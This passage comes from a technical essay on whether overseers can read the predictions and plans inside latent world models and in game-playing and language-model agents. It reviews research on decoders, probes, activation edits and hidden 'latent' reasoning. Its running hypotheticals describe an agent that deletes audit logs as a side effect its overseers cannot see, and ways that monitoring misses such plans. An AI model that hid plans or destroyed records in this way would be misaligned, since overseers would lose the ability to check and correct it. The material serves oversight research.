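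## Experiments on decoding the futures that a latent world model predicts

An overseer can notice the screen in front of the vault's camera only if the predicted state contains the screen and the decoder draws it. The contents of a predicted state depend largely on how developers trained the world model. Dreamer, MuZero and Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 all predict in latent space, but training compares Dreamer's predictions with images, MuZero's with rewards and moves, and V-JEPA 2's with other vectors.

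### Training on images, rewards or vectors

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. At each time step *t* it holds a vector *h*ₜ, which summarizes the past, and a vector *z*ₜ, which encodes the current image *x*ₜ. From these two vectors it has to reproduce the image, the reward *r*ₜ and a flag *c*ₜ for whether the episode continues. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, starts with

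*L*(pred) = −ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ) − ln *p*(*r*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ) − ln *p*(*c*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ).

Each term is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened. The other two parts, *L*(dyn) and *L*(rep), both measure the gap between the *z*ₜ that the network predicts from the past alone and the *z*ₜ that it computes once it has the image. Training on *L*(dyn) moves the prediction towards the computed value, while training on *L*(rep) moves the computed value towards the prediction, which makes the vectors easier to predict. The total is *L*(pred) + *L*(dyn) + 0.1 × *L*(rep).

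The image term matters most to an overseer. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that this term makes all information about the observations pass through the model's hidden state. The term also gives developers a working decoder. During a rollout there is no new image, so the network guesses *z*ₜ from *h*ₜ, and the decoder can draw the result. Given five images and a list of actions, DreamerV3 drew the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. *L*(rep) works against the image term, since dropping an unpredictable detail makes the vectors easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues keep the weight of *L*(rep) small partly because single pixels matter in some games.

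*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) trains Dreamer 4's world model in two stages. First, a tokenizer learns to compress video frames into vectors and to redraw the frames from them. Its loss is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and redrawn frames, plus 0.2 times a measure of how different the two look. The developers then freeze the tokenizer and train a dynamics model, which receives the actions and noisy versions of the vectors and learns to restore the clean ones. Its basic loss is the squared distance ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² between the restored vector and the true one. To predict a new frame, the dynamics model starts from noise and cleans it up in four passes, then the tokenizer's decoder draws the frame. Dreamer 4 learned the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings of human play. It found a diamond, which takes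 a person about 20 minutes, in 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

Several of Dreamer 4's design choices happen to make its forecasts more trustworthy. The part of the network that predicts frames does not receive the agent's current task as input, so the task can affect the forecast only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, a model trained on people who were trying to get diamonds, and often did, might predict a diamond just because the task is to get one. The developers also trained the dynamics on ordinary play rather than clips selected for success, to avoid what they call optimistic generations. During reinforcement learning, they normally update only the small networks that choose actions and estimate future reward. The agent therefore cannot earn reward by changing what the decoder shows, a condition on which Karnofsky's argument for tool AI depends.

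MuZero has no image term. For each of *K* predicted steps, its loss is

*l*(policy) + *l*(value) + *l*(reward),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The three terms compare the model's suggested moves with the moves that its search preferred, its estimate of future reward with the reward that followed, and its predicted immediate reward with the real one.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip. An encoder *E* turns the visible part *x* into vectors, and a predictor *P* guesses the vectors for the hidden patches. The loss is

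‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁,

where *y* is the video with the hidden patches put back, Δ marks where they were, and *Ē* is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The subscript 1 means that the loss adds up absolute differences. Training doesn't adjust *Ē* directly, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same vector. Using under 62 hours of robot video, Assran and colleagues then trained a second predictor that takes a robot's actions into account, and robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects. No part of the objective asks for a picture. Assran and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model can follow a moving object while ignoring details that nobody can predict, such as the position of each blade of grass.

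Even when a latent world model has no built-in decoder, researchers can train a readout for its vectors afterwards. Assran and colleagues trained a probe on the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, and it recognized movements in short clips with 77.3% accuracy. Another probe, which predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next, scored 39.7 on recall-at-5, a measure of how often the right action is among five guesses. The team also connected the encoder to a language model that answers questions about videos. But the probes learned common categories from thousands of labelled examples, which are seldom available for rare side effects.

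Developers are moving some Dreamer models in the same direction. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces image reconstruction with prediction of the next continuous vector. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3's image decoder with two replacements, one of which aligns the latent state with the encoder's vector for the current image. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the wider trend as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The 2026 robot planner that scores plans by their distance from a goal vector is part of this trend. An overseer of such a system has to ask for a decoder, since the developers no longer need one for training.

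### Two states that a planner can treat as one

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model can leave out when an agent uses it only for planning. Many planning methods repeat one calculation, called a Bellman update:

*T*[*v*](*s*) = the average of *r* + γ*v*(*s*′),

where *s* is the present state, *s*′ the next one, *r* the reward, *v* a function that assigns a worth to each state, and γ a number below 1 that discounts the future. The average runs over the actions that a given policy might take and the states that might follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions *v*, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

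Suppose the agent that has to free disk space runs a clean-up script that can leave the server in one of two states. Both have 40% of the disk free, but the audit logs are intact in the first and gone in the second. The reward depends only on free space and running services, and every later action brings the same reward from either state, so *v* is equal for both. Deep mode actually leads to the second state. A model that predicts the first still gets *r* + γ*v*(*s*′) exactly right, and the agent chooses the same plans as it would with a model that predicts the second.

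Training may therefore give the two states the same vector. Suppose an engineer then trains a decoder on 100 runs, with the logs intact in 95 and gone in five. The decoder gets the same input in all 100 runs, so it can't do better than one fixed output. If it has to choose a sentence, "logs intact" is correct 95% of the time but wrong whenever the logs are gone, and using a larger decoder wouldn't fix this.

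The same theory suggests a remedy. Add to the set a function *w* that is 1 when the logs exist and 0 when they don't. The false model then gives the wrong update for *w*, and training can correct it. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow, until only the true model is left. But somebody has to think of the audit logs first, and covering everything in this way is expensive. For a world with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, *m* sufficiently different policies and *k* independent functions leave at most

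|*S*| × (|*S*| × |*A*| − *m* × *k*)

numbers in the model undetermined. With 1,000 states, ten actions and ten policies, each new function removes 10,000 from a total of ten million. It takes 1,000 functions, as many as there are states, to bring the bound to zero.

Grimm and colleagues, like Murphy, see this freedom as a benefit. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticizes older methods because they may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. Those aspects include every side effect that the reward leaves out, which an overseer may want to know about.

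### What researchers found inside MuZero

Value equivalence permits a model to merge the two states but doesn't require it to. Experiments are needed to find out whether MuZero does, and the early ones used very small worlds. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The true state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, while MuZero's latent state had four. The researchers ran a grid of true states through the encoder and projected the resulting vectors into three dimensions. The grid came out bent and unevenly stretched but largely recognizable, even though MuZero was not trained to preserve it. This is encouraging for decoding. But position and velocity both affect whether the car reaches the top, so MountainCar has no equivalent of the audit logs,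 and the experiment could not show whether MuZero would drop such information.

In the same study, De Vries and colleagues computed the latent path of a successful run twice, once by encoding each real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the model predict the rest. The two paths repeatedly went through quite different regions of latent space. This is a problem for decoding predictions, because a decoder trained only on encoded observations would have to interpret predicted vectors unlike those it was trained on. De Vries and colleagues tried two extra loss terms to bring the paths together. One penalizes the distance between them, and the other trains a decoder on the predicted vectors. Both sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither helped on CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

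In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately MuZero's model predicts rewards. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and list of actions, they compared the sum of the rewards the model predicted with the sum from the real game. The error was close to zero over one or two steps and grew steadily up to the longest horizons they tested, which were ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout.

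He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. When they removed the learned policy that normally steers the search towards familiar moves, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. An overseer most needs forecasts for unusual plans, which are the ones the model was trained on least. The result also gives some support to the worry that the optimizer's curse is worse for strange plans than for ordinary ones.

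Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, decoded MuZero's predicted futures into images. They trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, and added the difference between the real and decoded observations to the loss. The table shows the playing strength with and without the decoder, and the main faults in the images. The scores for Go and Gomoku (five in a row) are Elo ratings, with the version without a decoder fixed at 1,000.

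| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Faults in the decoded pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stones blur by 20 predicted steps |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Some blurry, misplaced stones; more blur by 20 steps |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing even with no look-ahead; paddle and bricks blur later |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Moving figures unclear |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurry |

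Adding the decoder reduced playing strength little or not at all. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had reported the same for an earlier version with a reconstruction loss, and found that the loss made the model match the environment more closely. Developers of systems like MuZero could therefore add readable predictions without weakening play much, if at all, at least for games. The finding does not carry over to a MuZero trained in the usual way, because here the extra loss changed the vectors as well as training the decoder to read them.

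Guei and colleagues call the missing ball in Breakout a minor error. A ball covering four pixels takes up only 0.04% of their 96-by-96 image, but it is the most important thing on the screen for the player. An agent that scores 359 points must be tracking the ball, so the vector probably contained the ball's position and the decoder left it out. Guei and colleagues got better pictures by giving the decoder's loss 25 times the weight it had in the board games. At 15 times that weight or less, most of the Breakout pictures were wrong.

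They also decoded a search tree in Gomoku, drawing the board at each position the search considered. Legal positions came out accurately, but impossible ones, with a stone on an occupied point or play continuing after a win, came out blurred. Even so, MuZero's estimates of who would win stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. MuZero can therefore score a future correctly even when the decoded board is too blurred to make out.

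### A driving model that predicts traffic in two vectors

*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCDrive, which reasons in latent space about real traffic, whereas the MuZero studies dealt with games. LCDrive proposes one second of driving as ten small movements, then predicts the surrounding traffic for that second as two vectors. It does this five times to cover five seconds, then does the same for another candidate plan. These movements and vectors total 120 tokens, after which LCDrive outputs the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

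LCDrive reasons in latent space, but its candidate plans are readable. It picks each movement from a list of 1,024, the same list it uses for its final output, so an engineer can draw both candidates on a map. Its predictions of what would happen under each plan remain in latent vectors. An overseer can therefore see part of the process but none of the predicted outcomes, which is the reverse of what a latent planner with a decoder provides.

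Tan and colleagues built no decoder for the outcomes LCDrive predicts, and they list the difficulty of recovering something readable from the vectors as a limitation. Their illustrations of latent reasoning come from a variant that receives the true future as input, so the pictures show the recorded traffic and not LCDrive's predictions.

A decoder might recover the broad layout of the traffic, because the training data include the position of every vehicle used to compute each target vector. But two vectors have to summarize as many as 64 road users. The encoder was also first trained as part of a network that predicted trajectories, and the loss had no term for reproducing the positions, so the vectors may contain no information about a pedestrian who made no difference to that task.

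Even a perfect decoder would show a slightly wrong future. Tan and colleagues made the training targets by shifting the recorded movements of other road users to the viewpoint of a car on the proposed path. If the proposal has the car brake hard, the driver behind still carries on as in the recording. The targets therefore leave out how others would react to the car, which is a large part of what an overseer would want to see. LCDrive also makes no separate prediction for the path it finally drives, which differs from both candidates. In the variant with true traffic data, that path was on average 0.58 metres from the nearer candidate after reinforcement learning, enough to matter when passing a cyclist.

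LCDrive's advantage in accuracy over written reasoning is small enough that a developer who cares about oversight could reasonably keep the reasoning in text. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the average distance from the recorded driver's path was 1.76 metres with no reasoning, 1.65 with written reasoning and 1.63 with LCDrive. Collisions within five seconds occurred in 2.2%, 0.91% and 0.84% of clips, respectively. The paper states that LCDrive beat written reasoning in every type of scenario, but in its own table written reasoning did better in nine of 15, including cut-ins (1.88 metres against 2.39) and encounters with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users (1.66 against 1.71). The comparison is hard to interpret because the model with written reasoning had trained on far more data. Text also has faults, since, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model may write "go left" and then turn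 right.

### How a decoded future misleads

Decoded futures often wrongly fill gaps with whatever is typical. Hafner and colleagues had a person play Minecraft inside several world models, attempting 16 tasks such as building a small wall. Dreamer 4 responded correctly enough for the player to complete 14 of them, compared with five in Oasis, a large rival model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis added large structures that the player had never built, which Hafner and colleagues call autocompletion. An overseer who relied on such a forecast would approve a half-finished plan because the picture showed a finished building.

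Dreamer 4 does this much less, but its predictions stay consistent only over the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change. If the player turns back to a chest that went out of view a minute ago, the model generates what is there without any memory of the chest.

Predictions can also leave out rare events. Suppose that a robot's arm movement knocks over a glass 10% of the time, and that one number in the predicted vector is 1 if the glass falls and 0 if it doesn't. A model trained on squared error minimizes its loss by predicting the average, 0.1, which a decoder may draw as a faint smear or not at all. Under a loss that adds up absolute differences, like the one used to train V-JEPA 2, the best prediction is the median, which is 0, so the forecast has no trace of the risk. Dreamer avoids this by sampling, so about one rollout in ten should show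 the glass falling, but the overseer has to look at enough rollouts. If the risk is 1%, 20 rollouts have only an 18% chance of showing the accident at least once.

Blur in a decoded image can at least serve as a warning that the prediction may be unreliable. In the Gomoku tree, it appeared at positions that could not occur. Guei and colleagues also saw more of it in positions from early in training, which the finished model no longer encountered. A generator that always produces sharp images probably removes this signal, since invented details look as sharp as well-founded ones.

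Errors also build up along a rollout. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero on five-step predictions. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures matched the real game well when the model restarted from a real observation five steps earlier, but drifted away when it had predicted everything from the start. The drift was smaller in the board games. These errors affect the agent's search less than they affect a person who looks at one decoded branch, because the search averages the estimated values of many predicted positions. In Go, this average was much more accurate than the single estimates because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled.

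### Tests that would expose these faults

Some checks need no extra labels. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents by letting them see the real state only every so many steps. All of the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw the state every tenth step, and one variant, in a single run, coped with 200 steps between observations. An engineer can also wait until the predicted moment arrives, encode the real observation and compare the two vectors. When Guei and colleagues did this, the gap generally grew with longer rollouts. These checks can detect drift, but not information that the encoder leaves out. If the encoder gives the same vector whether or not the audit logs exist, the predicted and encoded vectors will match perfectly.

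To find omissions, an engineer needs labels for side effects that neither the world model nor the decoder saw in training. The engineer could collect pairs of runs with equal reward and equal free space, where one run in each pair deleted the logs. Pairing matters because in ordinary data, with one deletion in 100 runs, a decoder that always prints "logs intact" is 99% accurate, but on the pairs it scores 50%. The engineer then trains a probe to detect the deletion on half of the pairs and tests it on the rest, using both the vector that encodes the server after the script has run and the vector that the model predicted beforehand. If the probe works on the encoded vector but fails on the predicted one, the prediction step lost the information. If it works on both and the decoder still prints "logs intact", the decoder left the deletion out. If it fails on both, the encoder probably didn't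 preserve the information. Guei and colleagues scored their decoded observations by average error, which can't distinguish these cases.

The number of test cases needed depends on how reliable the decoder has to be. If it catches all of 300 side effects, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. Guarding against a hostile search through 1,000 candidates requires a miss rate below one in 100,000, and showing that at the same confidence would take about 300,000 cases without a miss. The test cases should come from plans that a search has found, because results from He and colleagues suggest that a model does worst on actions the agent rarely takes.

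Probes can find information that the agent never uses, so a further test is to change the latent state and see what else changes. Once a probe has found the latent direction that represents deleted logs, the engineer can shift a predicted vector along it, decode the result and have the agent score the plan again. If the decoded line changes but the score does not, the agent's score does not depend on whether the logs are deleted, and the overseer has to protect them. If the score changes but the decoded line does not, the problem is worse, because the agent's choice depends on something that the display does not show. The engineer should repeat the test with random shifts of the same size, since almost any large change can push a vector into a region where both the score and the decoded text are meaningless.

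## Experiments on recovering the search inside game-playing agents

Researchers can probe and edit an agent's latent state to study how it plans as well as what it predicts. They have done this mostly with games, where the rules are exact and the right plan is usually known, so they can tell whether what they find inside the network is a sensible plan.

These experiments can show that an agent's activations contain a plan, that the plan affects its behaviour, or which rule selected the plan. In the agent that has to free disk space, a probe might detect a plan to run the clean-up script in deep mode, but the agent might not use that information when it acts. If researchers erase the plan from the activations and the agent compresses old logs instead, they have shown that the plan affects behaviour. Process-level transparency also requires the rule by which the agent chose deep mode over moving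 the backups, which neither result reveals. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes part of this distinction, stating that probes mainly show that information is present and interventions mainly show that behaviour depends on it.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent called a DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. In each of three layers, the DRC stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. It updates these numbers three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. The agent is model-free, which means it learned from reward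 alone and has no separate world model or search procedure.

Bush and colleagues began by choosing two facts about each square that a planner would find useful. One is whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction. The other is whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. To get the correct answers, the researchers let the agent finish each level and recorded what it did. For each value *k*, the probe computes a score

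*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*,

where *g* is the list of 32 numbers at the square and *w*ₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The value with the highest score is the probe's prediction. With only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, the probe has little capacity to work out a plan itself. Probes that received the board instead of the agent's activations did far worse, so most of the work must have happened inside the agent.

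The researchers then drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board at each tick. The arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some ran into an obstacle, and longer routes replaced them. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

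To test whether the arrows mattered, they built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ.

A trial succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates on 200 levels of each type, along with the rates for random weights of similar size.

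| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, so a success rate of 30% would have meant little without them for comparison. Edits using the probe weights had success rates well above that. Bush and colleagues therefore detected a plan and showed that it affects behaviour. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of pictures in which a better route replaces a bad one, and these do not show the rule behind the change.

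### Extra thinking time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, and tested it on harder levels. Their probes had F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for the agent's own direction. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

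They then changed the activations *h* by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *p* · *h*) / ‖*p*‖²,

where *p* is the probe's list of weights. This changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, but the agent's direction in only 7.1%. Some of the failures were reasonable, since the network resisted edits that would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. The probe for the agent's direction could therefore forecast fairly well where the agent would walk, using information that had little effect on where it walked.

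In the same study, giving the DRC six extra steps of thinking at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, largely because it no longer pushed the first box too early. The agent also sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the plan decoded from the agent's activations had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Making the agent wait six steps before acting removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. The circling looks like a fault to an overseer who sees only actions, but the activations show that the agent hasn't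 finished planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for the selection rule, without success. They found no probe that could read off a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans.

### The circuits that build and choose a plan

A year later, much of the same team examined the same network's weights and found that plans compete within it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand. Each channel holds one number for each square of the board. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, these numbers represent parts of routes. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box right from there. Anyone who knows what each path channel represents can read the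 plan without a probe.

Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

The network builds a route in small steps, starting with weights that respond to boxes and targets and mark the squares next to them. Small filters called plan extension kernels then copy each mark to the next square in the same direction or, more weakly, around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same filters carry back along the route, erasing its last few steps until another route can take over. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

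Taufeeque and colleagues tested these steps by interfering with them. When they made the negative numbers positive, the neighbouring part of the route remained in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and in 48.9% for channels that hold short-term plans. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when the researchers cut the connections through which the channels suppress each other.

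This is the closest any of the studies comes to a selection rule, but an overseer who had watched the agent only on ordinary levels would probably have inferred the wrong one. The agent usually takes the shortest route, as one would expect when each step reduces its reward. But the path channels do not represent a route's length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers set up a level with one route of length 13 and another of length 7, and started the network with both routes two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger when it arrived. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

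Knowing the circuits also let the researchers repair a failure. The network could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because the marks faded along the way. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They could not label 21 of the channels, and they do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen plan, and they cannot identify why. However, they found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. The contrast with the 2024 study also shows that failing to find a search inside a network is weak evidence that the network has none.

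### Predictions in an agent without a world model

Whether an agent is model-based doesn't determine whether an overseer can read its predictions. The DRC is model-free, but its box channels predict what will happen to the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that its filters encode part of a transition model, such as where a pushed box ends up. MuZero has an explicit world model, but an overseer needs an added decoder to read its predictions.

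A separate world model still has practical advantages. An engineer knows which component makes the predictions and can use it to predict the outcome of any plan, including one the agent never considered. The DRC's predictions cover only the routes it is working on, and researchers had to find where in the network they are represented. Other model-free agents may not make such predictions at all. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of Sokoban network and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

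### Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Some of the earliest evidence of this kind came from a much larger network that plays chess. Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with an explicit search. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

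In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers tested whether the network represents the player's second move before it makes the first. A probe predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The researchers then replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect of 0.55. The researchers also examined the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. They found that a single one often carries information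 from the player's second move back to the first. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues detected planned moves and showed that they matter, but did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two good lines. Disrupting the later move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, which suggests that it compares the two. Cruz also found weak traces of the player's fourth move, but could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

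Leela's network can contain an active plan and still choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would make if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final layer did not. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. A probe identified the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and blocking information from that move still lowered the odds of the right first move.

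The later layers increasingly favour safe play, and in 68.3% of these puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution, which was typically a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved. The experiment identifies a preference that influences which move the network chooses, but the researchers do not know how the network implements it.

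Leela's network also estimates who will win from a position. In 97.0% of the puzzles with a lost solution, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. An overseer who could read both the planned line and these estimates would have incorrectly predicted that the network would play the right move. Such cases are a minority, since the network solved 88.6% of the general set, but they show that even an accurate reading of a plan and its predicted value may not reveal what the agent will do.

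Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow the whole computation in a newer Leela network. They trained simpler substitutes for the network's layers that split its activations into many features, without choosing concepts in advance, and then inferred what a feature means from the positions that activate it. In one position, White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Switching off a feature that marks one of White's own pawns raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute its low initial probability to an overestimate of the need to defend.

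That explains a choice, but it took a detailed study of a single position. Across many positions, only about 7% of the features that mattered most for either of the network's top two moves mattered for both. An overseer who traced only the top move would therefore learn little about what supported the second.

### Obstacles to using these methods on other agents

These networks are small. The looped language model of Geiping and colleagues is about 2,700 times the size of Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC. A team can inspect the DRC's 96 channels by hand, but not the activations of a large language model. The layout of the networks also helped. Both the DRC and Leela keep separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew roughly where to look for a planned push or chess move. They would not have that guide for an agent that works on a server, because a server has no such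 grid.

Most of the studies also looked for concepts the researchers had chosen beforehand, so a probe for box directions, for example, can't reveal a plan about anything else. Lin and colleagues avoid this restriction, but people still have to interpret the features, and some remain obscure. Bush and colleagues labeled their training data by watching what the agent did next, thousands of times, but an overseer worried about a rare and harmful plan may have no examples of the agent carrying it out. These agents also gained nothing in training from hiding their plans, so the results do not show how well the methods would work on an agent that did.

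Actions in these games also have few kinds of consequences. In Sokoban, the plan to push a box to the right and the prediction that it will end up one square to the right are nearly the same information, so reading the plan also reveals the predicted outcome. On the server, "run the script in deep mode" and "the audit logs will be gone" are separate facts, so a probe could detect the plan in an agent that has no representation of the loss of the logs.

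## Experiments on reading latent reasoning in language models

Researchers can use a language model's vocabulary to read its latent states, although they have no board squares to guide them to the relevant information. The model's last stage turns a hidden state into a probability for every token, so researchers can apply that stage to a latent state and see which words it favours. This technique, the logit lens, is much like the one Sandmann and colleagues used to read moves from Leela's intermediate layers. Words can describe any subject, so a readout could in principle include words about the audit logs as easily as words about the clean-up script. How far an overseer can trust the readout depends partly on how the model learned to produce its latent states.

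### Three ways to train continuous thoughts

Two of the most studied latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, run the same loop. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write it as

*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ) and *e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ),

where *x* is the question, *F* the language model, *h*ₜ its last hidden state after *t* latent steps, and *e*ₜ₊₁ the vector that it receives as its next input. Coconut feeds *h*ₜ back unchanged, while CODI first passes it through a small trained network *g*. After a set number of steps, the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer.

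Coconut and CODI are trained differently. Coconut's training replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones and computes the loss only on the remaining text. CODI trains one model to answer the same questions both with written reasoning and with continuous thoughts. An extra loss pulls the model's hidden state just before the answer when it uses continuous thoughts towards the matching hidden state when it uses written reasoning, so the model learns from its own written reasoning. Because this loss compares the two only at that point, individual thoughts don't have to match individual written steps.

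In SIM-CoT (supervised implicit chain of thought), a method from Wei and colleagues, an extra decoder receives each continuous thought during training and has to write out the corresponding step of a worked solution. If the second step is "12 × 3 = 36", the decoder must produce that text from the second thought. Training adjusts both the decoder and the model that produced the thought to reduce the decoder's errors. Afterward, users can remove the decoder to save computation or keep it to print each thought as text. Wei and colleagues added this supervision because latent reasoning can become unstable as it scales up, with the thoughts growing alike and drifting away from the vectors that represent words.

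SIM-CoT gives an overseer a line of text for each thought, but the decoder learned from worked solutions what to write. If the model takes a shortcut on a problem, the decoder may still print the standard step, just as a decoder in the vault example might report what a person would expect.

### Counting the computation between readable states

Before examining what a model's latent states contain, a developer can ask how much hidden reasoning its architecture allows. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify the necessity to think out loud that Korbak and colleagues described. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a readable state.

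The three Google DeepMind researchers calculate depth by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding *n* numbers takes a depth of log₂ *n*, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

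The toy network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
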